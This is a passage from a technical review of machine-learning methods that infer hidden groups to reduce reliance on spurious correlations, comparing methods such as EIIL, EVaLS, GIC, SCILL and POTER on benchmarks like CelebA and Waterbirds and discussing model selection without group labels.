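At 85%, the three corrections are too close to rank. At 95%, EVaLS leads DFR by 8.4 points, but DFR with labels for both attributes did 34.55 points better than DFR with only style labels. Sampling by loss closed about a quarter of the gap left by the missing colour labels. It also lowered average accuracy, which was four to six points below DFR's.

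The design favours methods that learn from a model's mistakes, because colour, the unlabelled cue, is stronger than style, the labelled one. In the 95% version, ERM classified about 98% of images correctly when only style was misleading, 63% to 69% when only colour was, and 37% to 39% when both were. Most high-loss images therefore have a misleading colour, and a method that samples them weakens the link between colour and class even if nobody has identified colour as a cue. If the labelled attribute had been the stronger cue, DFR would probably have done much better.

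How examples are chosen also matters. When Ghaznavi and colleagues replaced EVaLS's samples with misclassified images and an equal number of randomly chosen, correctly classified ones, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell from 82.1% to 78.4%, slightly below DFR's.

### Imbalance without a strong spurious cue

EIIL splits the data where a reference model's errors vary most, and it needs that model to rely on the attribute. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how well its splits separated the true groups. For each class, they calculated the difference in the minority group's share between EIIL's two subsets, which they call the *group shift*.

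The average shift was 28.7 percentage points on the datasets with spurious correlations. This somewhat overstates EIIL's performance, because six of the nine values in the average come from UrbanCars and CelebA's non-blond class is left out. The shift was 14.1 points in CelebA's blond class and 3.6 points in its non-blond class. It was only 0.8 points in the smaller class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two of the three MultiNLI classes.

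The group shift equals π − ω in the formula for the effect of upsampling, (q − f)(π − ω), so when the shift is small, upsampling with such labels barely changes the minority share. Suppose upsampling raises the flagged examples from 20% to 50% of a class. With a shift of 14.1 points, the share of men in CelebA's blond class would rise from 6% to about 10%. With a shift of 1.1 points, the share of MultiNLI's entailment pairs that contain a negation word would rise from 2.2% to 2.5%. Further upsampling would hardly help, because even if every pair in the class were a flagged example, only about 3% would contain a negation word.

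The figures for MultiNLI are low partly because some groups are rare. If EIIL's subsets were equal in size, a group that makes up 2.2% of its class could produce a shift of at most 4.4 points. Ghaznavi and colleagues offer another explanation, that the attribute in these datasets does not predict the class and so has little effect on the model outputs EIIL uses to form its subsets. This explanation fits CivilComments better than MultiNLI. In the CivilComments training data, 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, whereas 76% of MultiNLI pairs with a negation word are contradictions.

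Training on such groups can lower worst-group accuracy (WGA). Ghaznavi and colleagues list a WGA of 61.2% on MultiNLI for Group DRO with EIIL's groups, compared with 64.8% for ERM. On CivilComments, the same method reached 67.0%, compared with 61.2% for ERM. That gain may not come from EIIL's split, because the inferred groups also separate toxic from non-toxic comments, and balancing the classes helps a great deal on that dataset.

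### Two conditions for a useful split

A split can separate the groups well for one cue and still hide another. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) give two conditions that inferred subsets must meet. They study *invariant learning*, which penalises a classifier if its output means different things in different environments. Each environment here is a subset that contains examples of every class, like the two that EIIL produces.

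The *falsity exposure* criterion requires every misleading cue to change its relation to the class between environments. Formally, for any h computed from the spurious features, if P(y | h, e) is the same in every environment e, then h must carry no information about the class, so P(y | h) = P(y). A cue that violates this criterion looks as reliable as a real feature, and the best classifier under the penalty will use it.

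The *label balance* criterion requires the classes to have the same proportions in every environment. The reason follows from Bayes' rule. If a classifier's output f depends only on the real feature, then

P(y=1 | f, e) / P(y=0 | f, e) = [ P(y=1 | e) / P(y=0 | e) ] × [ P(f | y=1) / P(f | y=0) ].

The last factor is the same in every environment if the real and spurious features are independent within each class, as Chen and colleagues assume. If the class proportions differ, the left side differs too, and the penalty falls on the classifier that the method should find. Changes in class proportions distort GIC's spurious term for the same reason. EIIL's split of MultiNLI badly violates the criterion, with a ratio of the first class to the second of 2.87 in one subset and 0.17 in the other.

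Chen and colleagues illustrate falsity exposure with two binary spurious features of unequal strength, which they built into PC-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the training set, the digit's colour matches the class in 90% of images, and the position of a small black patch matches it in 70%, independently of colour. A model that uses only these two cues follows colour whenever they disagree, so its mistakes are exactly the images with a misleading colour. Splitting the data by those mistakes gives a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%. The patch matches the class in 70% of both subsets, so the split reveals only the colour cue. Enlarging the minority until the subsets are equal would make colour useless, but the patch would still match the class 70% of the time.

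Chen and colleagues' own method, SCILL, sorts examples more finely and then balances the classes:

1. Train a reference model that relies on the spurious features.
2. Within the current set of examples, test whether the model's outputs differ between the two classes, using a t-statistic.
3. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, split the set at the median output, and repeat the test on both halves. On PC-MNIST this gave nine subsets.
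4. Give each example the weight P(y) / P(y | e), where e is its subset, so that every subset has the same class proportions.
5. Train a new classifier on the weighted examples, with the invariance penalty.

Within each final subset, the spurious features give almost no further information about the class. The class proportions still differ greatly between subsets, and the weights correct this. Among PC-MNIST images where colour and patch both indicate class 1, about 95% belong to class 1. The few that belong to class 0 would each get a weight of 11, and the others a weight of 0.52. The formula is Kamiran and Calders's, with inferred subsets in place of known groups. This method rebalances the data using inferred labels, but it balances classes within subsets instead of equalising subset sizes.

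The next table gives average accuracy on a PC-MNIST test set where neither cue predicts the class. Chen and colleagues flipped a quarter of the class labels, so the highest possible accuracy is about 75%. All rows with a split use the same penalty, and all were tuned on examples from the test distribution.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 54.5 ± 0.6 |
| EIIL's inferred split | 63.6 ± 0.7 |
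| True majority and minority | 63.9 ± 0.6 |
| SCILL | 67.5 ± 0.2 |
| SCILL without the weights | 53.5 ± 1.4 |
| SCILL with the true spurious features | 70.2 ± 0.4 |

Perfect majority and minority labels brought no real improvement over the labels EIIL inferred. The split itself was the limiting factor, so inferring it more accurately could not help.

Removing the weights lowered SCILL's score by 14 points, leaving it no better than ERM. The weights also have to be fairly accurate. In the version with the true spurious features, understating one class's share by a sixth lowered the score by about five points, and halving the share lowered it by eleven. But these losses depend on the penalty. With a penalty that compares the classifier's average outputs separately for each class, removing the weights reduced the score by less than half a point.

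Balancing alone did not make up for a poor split. Chen and colleagues trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words no longer indicate that one sentence follows from the other. EIIL reached 66.4%, but adding the class weights to its subsets lowered this to 63.9%, about the same as ERM. SCILL reached 68.7%.

### When the minority group itself changes

Balancing also assumes that the minority examples available for training resemble those the classifier will meet later. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when they do not. They changed only the minority group, in three datasets:

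- In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in the training set and all wear glasses in the test set.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and seabirds, such as gulls, in the test.
- In CMNIST, the coloured digits, the test images of one group are rotated by 90 degrees.

Every method tested on these versions had the true group labels. DFR here retrains on training data instead of the validation set. PDE starts training on a small balanced subset and gradually adds the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the original test set and on the changed one, in that order.

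| Method | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 → 65.9 | 90.6 → 91.7 | 89.3 → 59.8 |
| LISA | 73.3 → 42.9 | 89.2 → 79.1 | 89.3 → 60.6 |
| DFR | 59.8 → 28.0 | 90.2 → 89.2 | 80.7 → 50.3 |
| PDE | 72.6 → 65.3 | 90.3 → 84.4 | 91.0 → 56.3 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 73.6 → 71.8 | 90.8 → 93.7 | 90.4 → 72.1 |

On CelebA, ERM scored 47.7% on the original test set. The four existing methods' gains over that score shrank by 69% to 92% on the changed data. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, since ERM would probably also do worse on blond men with glasses, but Jo and colleagues do not report its score on the changed data. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the changed scores are also based on few photographs.

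The Waterbirds figures understate the effect because Jo and colleagues corrected three mislabelled species while building the changed version, which made the task easier. With the same correction applied to the original data, Group DRO scored 94.1%. Compared with that score, the change of species lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas the comparison with the uncorrected data had shown a gain of 1.1 points.

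A classifier cannot learn about men with glasses from extra copies of men without them. Jo and colleagues' method trains on altered versions of each example, moving its features in the direction that raises the loss most. The largest allowed move is ε/√n_g, where n_g is the group's size, so examples from smaller groups can move further. With CelebA's original counts, the limit for blond men would be about seven times that for non-blond women. On the changed CelebA, the method kept 11.5 points more accuracy than the best existing method, but it still lost 18 points.

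Jo and colleagues did not test group-inference methods on the changed data. Those methods could create a similar mismatch even with an unchanged test set. For example, GIC leaves some long-haired men out of its inferred group of blond men.

### The limit on identifying spurious features

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which features were spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that inputs and class labels alone cannot reveal which features are spurious, however much data there is. They show that for any such dataset with a spurious feature related to the class, a different process with different real and spurious features could have produced the same data.

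Their example has two binary features and two environments of equal size. In the pooled data, feature A matches the class 75% of the time and feature B 85% of the time, independently within each class. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | A matches the class in environments 1 and 2 | B matches the class in environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A is real, B is spurious | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% |
| B is real, A is spurious | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% |

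Anyone who knows which environment each example came from can tell the two explanations apart, because only the real feature has the same relation to the class in every environment. Once the environments are pooled, both explanations produce identical data, so no algorithm can distinguish them.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with two sets of coloured digits. In CMNIST, shape is the real feature and colour is misleading. In MCOLOR, they reversed the roles. They provided the true environment labels to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding a classifier that is optimal in every environment at once.

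| Test accuracy | CMNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 ± 0.1 | 80.1 ± 0.6 |
| EIIL | 67.2 ± 3.3 | 17.8 ± 0.4 |
| IRM with known environments | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 84.7 ± 0.3 |
| Training on the real feature only | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |

EIIL assumes that whatever the reference model relies on is spurious. This assumption holds for CMNIST but not for MCOLOR, where EIIL turned a good classifier into one that was usually wrong.

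Ghaznavi and colleagues argue that EVaLS is consistent with this result because it is meant only to make a trained model less reliant on its shortcuts, not to identify spurious attributes. But the method still relies on the assumption that the model's high-loss examples reveal a shortcut and not a legitimate feature.

A validation set with different group proportions can supply the missing information. Whether an example comes from the training or validation set then acts as a known environment label. GIC relies on this difference in proportions, and also on the relation between the real feature and the class staying the same across the two sets.

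Rebalancing the validation set with inferred labels cannot substitute for a real difference between the training and validation sets. In Lin and colleagues' example, suppose the validation set has the same proportions as the pooled training data. If the first round of inference picks feature A as spurious, and rebalancing makes A independent of the class in the validation set, A will match the class 75% of the time in the training set and 50% in the validation set, while feature B will match it 85% of the time in both. A second round will then conclude that A is spurious whether or not it is, so its result is no evidence that the first guess was right.

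Other records can help where the validation set does not. Lin and colleagues suggest using the time or place of each example's collection, which is often easy to obtain. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples into environments from such a record alone, choosing the division that most exposes unstable features. It works only if the spurious feature's relation to the class varies with the record. ZIN would fail if the real feature's relation to the class also varied with the record, just as GIC would fail if the validation set had that fault.

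## Choosing a model with inferred validation groups

Upsampling a validation set cannot change the WGA measured on it, because copying every example in a group the same number of times leaves that group's accuracy unchanged. Average accuracy does change, because the enlarged groups make up more of the set. The table shows this for three hypothetical models on CelebA's validation set. In the upsampled set, the true groups of blond women and blond men each grow to 8,276 images, as under GIC's readjustment rule.

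| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 97% | 92% | 93% |
| Non-blond men | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Blond women | 88% | 92% | 97% |
| Blond men | 45% | 84% | 74% |
| WGA, original set | 45% | 84% | 74% |
| WGA, enlarged set | 45% | 84% | 74% |
| Average accuracy, original set | 96.1% | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| Average accuracy, enlarged set | 82.4% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

Someone selecting by average accuracy would pick model A on the original set but model B on the enlarged one, while someone selecting by worst-group accuracy would pick model B on both.

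WGA can still change if some images in a group are copied more often than others. This happens when the copies are drawn at random, which here adds noise of about 0.4 points to model B's accuracy on blond men. A second round of inference can cause a larger distortion, because the new groups mix images that the first round copied many times with images it did not copy, and the heavily copied images dominate the score. Scoring on the original validation set avoids both problems.

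### How label errors change the score

Wrong group labels do alter measured WGA. If the errors are random, a model's accuracy on an inferred minority group is

π · a_min + (1 − π) · a_maj,

where π is the precision of the label, and a_min and a_maj are the model's accuracies on the true minority and majority of that class. The next table applies this to the same three models. It assumes that the method flags 80% of blond men, along with 5% or 20% of blond women, and labels the non-blond images correctly.

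| Measured WGA | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 45% | 84% | 74% |
| Precision 50% | 66% | 88% | 85% |
| Precision 20% | 79% | 90% | 92% |

Every score overstates accuracy on blond men, because the flagged group also contains blond women, who are easier for all three models to classify. At a precision of 50%, the ranking is still correct. At 20%, model C ranks first, although it is ten points worse than model B on blond men. Model C is five points better on blond women, so it scores higher than model B on the flagged group once precision falls below one third.

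Label errors also weaken the main reason for selecting by WGA. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's accuracy on any mixture of the groups cannot fall below its WGA. When the groups are inferred, this guarantee holds only for mixtures of those inferred groups, and a test set full of blond men is not such a mixture. At 50% precision, model A has a measured WGA of 66% but would score 45% on that test set.

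### How much selection matters

Han and Zou trained classifiers on the groups GIC inferred, with and without early stopping based on the validation set's true groups. Each entry gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) without this early stopping, then with it.

| Final training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CMNIST | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 80.1 → 86.3 | 86.9 → 89.4 | 65.1 → 72.2 | 67.6 → 72.5 |
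| Upsampling | 77.7 → 84.1 | 84.2 → 87.2 | – | – |
| Subsampling | 80.0 → 83.5 | 84.1 → 86.1 | – | – |
| Group DRO | 77.1 → 80.2 | 76.7 → 82.1 | – | – |

Early stopping added 4.4 points on average, more than the 3.0 points from readjusting the comparison data. When GIC used unlabelled comparison data, the gain reached 11 points for upsampling on Waterbirds. These figures understate the role of true labels because Han and Zou took the other training settings from earlier papers, several of which had used group-labelled validation data to find them.

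JTT depends on early stopping even more. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) reports a WGA of 56.0% for JTT on CelebA without early stopping, compared with the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues had reported.

In experiments by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, using group labels only to select the model gave a higher WGA than using them only for training. Averaged over four datasets, ordinary ERM reached 73.5% when the labels were used only for selection. When the labels were used only for training and the model was selected by average accuracy, subsampling the true groups reached 68.4% and group DRO reached 65.6%.

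### Inferred environments as a substitute

EVaLS, which retrains on high-loss and low-loss examples, can be tuned without group labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues randomly split the validation set into two halves, one for retraining and one for selecting settings. They apply EIIL to the selection half to get two environments, and divide each environment by class. They choose the settings with the highest *worst environment accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy on any of these subsets.

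They also tried this rule with DFR and AFR. The true-group scores for those two methods come from earlier papers, so the runs may differ in other ways.

| WGA | Waterbirds, true groups | Waterbirds, inferred | CelebA, true groups | CelebA, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVaLS | 89.4 | 88.4 | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 85.6 |
| AFR | 90.4 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 72.5 |

EVaLS's results under the two criteria are too close to tell apart, although on Waterbirds, using inferred environments made the results vary much more between runs (3.1 points compared with 0.3). AFR lost eight to ten points. DFR lost little, probably because it still retrained on true groups, which made most of its candidate models good.

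The success of EVaLS on CelebA is surprising given how poorly EIIL separates the groups there. The share of men in the blond class differs by only 14 points between the two environments, so a model that is 43 points worse on blond men than on blond women, like model A above, would show a difference of only about six points between environments. Even a poor choice of model could do only moderate damage, though, because WGA on the selection half varied by about 16 points on CelebA and 10 on Waterbirds over all the settings Ghaznavi and colleagues tried. They did not use the rule on CivilComments or MultiNLI, where EIIL's environments barely differ for some classes. If the share of a group differed by one point between environments, a 43-point gap between groups would produce a difference of less than half a point between environments.

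How the environments are formed also matters. Splitting the selection half by the ERM model's errors lowered EVaLS's WGA to 82.1% on Waterbirds and 48.4% on CelebA. The ERM model has zero accuracy on its own errors by definition, so this criterion favours models that reverse its predictions, including its correct predictions on mislabelled images. The model selected on CelebA had an average accuracy of only 69.5%. Ghaznavi and colleagues also replaced the ERM model's last layer with a random one and split the data by the resulting model's errors. This worked as well as EIIL on Waterbirds (88.7%) but less well on CelebA (78.1%), where results varied by five points between runs.

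### Pseudo-groups from clustering

Roburin and colleagues' method, GRAMCLUST, groups images by visual style. It briefly trains an image network and calculates a *Gram matrix* for each image, which records how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together. These matrices capture texture and colour more than layout. The k-means algorithm then uses them to sort the training images into clusters, and each combination of cluster and class is a pseudo-group. GRAMCLUST trains a classifier on the pseudo-groups with Group DRO. To select a model, it assigns each validation image to one of the training clusters and compares models by their lowest accuracy on any of the resulting pseudo-groups.

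Roburin and colleagues compared pseudo-group selection with the published settings that Sagawa and colleagues had chosen for Group DRO using true groups. On Waterbirds, both gave a WGA of 85.3%. On CelebA, WGA was 80.3% with pseudo-group selection and 77.9% with the published settings. The CelebA result suggests that tuning a method on its own pseudo-groups can work at least as well as copying published settings. It does not show that pseudo-groups are better than true groups for selection, because the published settings were tuned for different training groups.

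On the Waterbirds validation set, the clusters matched the true backgrounds for 93.4% of images. The same error rate would be more harmful on a skewed set. Among CelebA's blond validation images, for example, clusters with that error rate would group about 170 men and 190 women as male, so only 47% of the images in that group would show men. The 93.4% also slightly favours the method, because Roburin and colleagues used the true backgrounds to compare network layers and took their main features from the layer that matched best.

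### When the groups hide a cue

An inferred split can also be useless for model selection because of what it leaves out. Chen and colleagues tested three selection methods on PC-MNIST, the digit images with a strong colour cue and a weaker patch cue that matches the class in 70% of training images. The first method used ordinary validation accuracy, the second used examples from the test distribution, and the third, TEV, adapted an existing validation rule to the inferred groups. The table gives test accuracy with the IRM penalty. Neither cue predicts the class in the test set, where guessing gives 50%.

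| Groups used | Ordinary validation | Inferred groups (TEV) | Test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 50.6 | 51.0 | 63.6 |
| True majority and minority | 50.7 | 50.7 | 63.9 |
| SCILL | 62.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

Selection on inferred groups was as good as selection on the test distribution with SCILL's finer groups, which expose both cues, but hardly better than guessing with EIIL's. The model that TEV selected for EIIL scored 69.8% on ordinary validation data and 51.0% on the test set, almost exactly what a model that follows only the patch would score. EIIL's groups do not expose the patch, so a model that relies on it looks robust. Accurate labels for the same coarse split did not improve selection.

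The choice of criterion mattered much less when Chen and colleagues trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, where SCILL's accuracy was between 68.7% and 69.8% under all three criteria.

### Mean accuracy on a balanced validation set

Jo and colleagues' 2026 paper contains a result that seems to make group labels unnecessary for selection. Their method, POTER, weights the training examples by comparing them with a reference set, normally the validation images of the minority groups. It calculates the cheapest way to move the training examples, in feature space, onto reference examples of the same class. Each training example i gets a number fᵢ, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example counted for more, and a weight

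wᵢ ∝ exp(−fᵢ/τ),

where τ controls how uneven the weights are. Examples from regions that are crowded in the training set but sparse in the reference set get low weights. POTER then trains a single network with these weights.

With true validation group labels, POTER reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds. Jo and colleagues also tested a version without group labels, using the whole validation set as the reference and selecting the model by mean validation accuracy. This version reached 89.3%, only 1.6 points lower.

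They note that the balanced validation set probably helped. Half of the Waterbirds validation images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, compared with 5% of the training images. A ten-point drop in accuracy on both of these minority groups therefore lowers mean validation accuracy by five points. On CelebA, a ten-point drop on blond men lowers mean accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the failure would hardly show.

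The reference set also changed, and matching a balanced one gives the minority groups more weight without any group labels. On CelebA, where the training and validation proportions are nearly the same, matching the validation set would barely change the weight of blond men. The 89.3% also depends indirectly on group labels, because Sagawa and colleagues used them to balance the Waterbirds validation set. Jo and colleagues report this comparison only for Waterbirds.

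### Using the same examples more than once

When a practitioner has only one validation set for inferring groups, rebalancing, retraining and selecting a model, the most obvious mistake is to retrain and select on the same examples. A flexible model can memorise 182 photographs of blond men. Its accuracy on them then measures memorisation, and selection would favour the settings that overfit most.

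Splitting the data prevents this only if the split comes before the upsampling. Suppose someone first makes 45 copies of each photograph of a blond man and then randomly divides the images into two halves. Practically every such photograph would appear in both halves, so the selection half would contain no new blond men.

Labelling errors shared by the sampling and selection data are harder to remove. If a rule labels long-haired blond men as women, rebalancing gives them too little weight, and a score based on the same rule hides the resulting errors by counting these men as blond women. The rule makes the same mistake on new images. Inferring the selection groups with a different method gives some protection if that method makes different errors. EVaLS uses separate images and different rules for sampling and selection, but both rules rely on the outputs of the same ERM model.

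GIC's readjustment carries less risk of memorisation because the final classifier never trains on the validation images. But Han and Zou used the same validation set as comparison data and for early stopping. Their stopping rule used true group labels, which protected them from shared labelling errors. Someone without those labels wouldn't have that protection.

### Splitting the data when the smallest group is small

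A cautious procedure for retraining follows from these problems:

1. Split the original validation examples into a retraining part and a selection part, keeping the class proportions equal. Put near-duplicates in the same part.
2. Infer groups in the retraining part, and upsample only there.
3. Label the selection part with a rule fitted on other data, preferably of a different kind, and leave its group sizes unchanged.
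4. Choose the settings with the highest WGA over the inferred groups, and check accuracy on each class as well.
5. Refit with the chosen settings on all the validation data, and measure the result on a separate test set.

Splitting the validation set makes accuracy estimates much less precise when the smallest group has fewer than 200 examples. An even split of CelebA's validation set leaves about 91 blond men in each part. For a model that classifies 85% of them correctly, the standard error rises from 2.6 to 3.7 points, and each photograph changes the measured accuracy by 1.1 points. Picking the best of many settings also biases its measured accuracy upward. If 50 settings all had a true accuracy of 85% and independent errors, the best would appear about eight points better than it was. The actual bias is smaller, because the models are tested on the same photographs and make many of the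 same mistakes. Without group labels, nobody can guarantee that the blond men are split evenly. By chance, one part could easily have 80 of them and the other 102.

A small validation set seems to hurt retraining less than selection. On CelebA, DFR reached 88.7% WGA with 92 images per group in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, and 88.3% with 182 in Kirichenko and colleagues'. Cutting POTER's Waterbirds reference set from 599 images to about 60, with the selection procedure unchanged, lowered WGA only from 90.9% to 89.8%. These results used true group labels, but they suggest giving the larger part of a small validation set to selection. This is harder with EVaLS, which Ghaznavi and colleagues warn may struggle on small datasets because it retrains on so few examples.

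Cross-validation would use the data more fully. It splits the validation set into, say, five parts, retrains the model on four and scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been scored. All 182 blond men then contribute to the selection score, and no model is scored on images it trained on. The group labels for each part must also come from a rule fitted on other data. Five fits take little compute when only the last layer is retrained, but far more when the whole network is.

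It also helps to choose a method that depends less on careful model selection. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated their selection among models trained without early stopping and with little weight penalty. WGA fell by 6.5 to 12 points for six of the seven methods, but by only 1.5 points for group subsampling.
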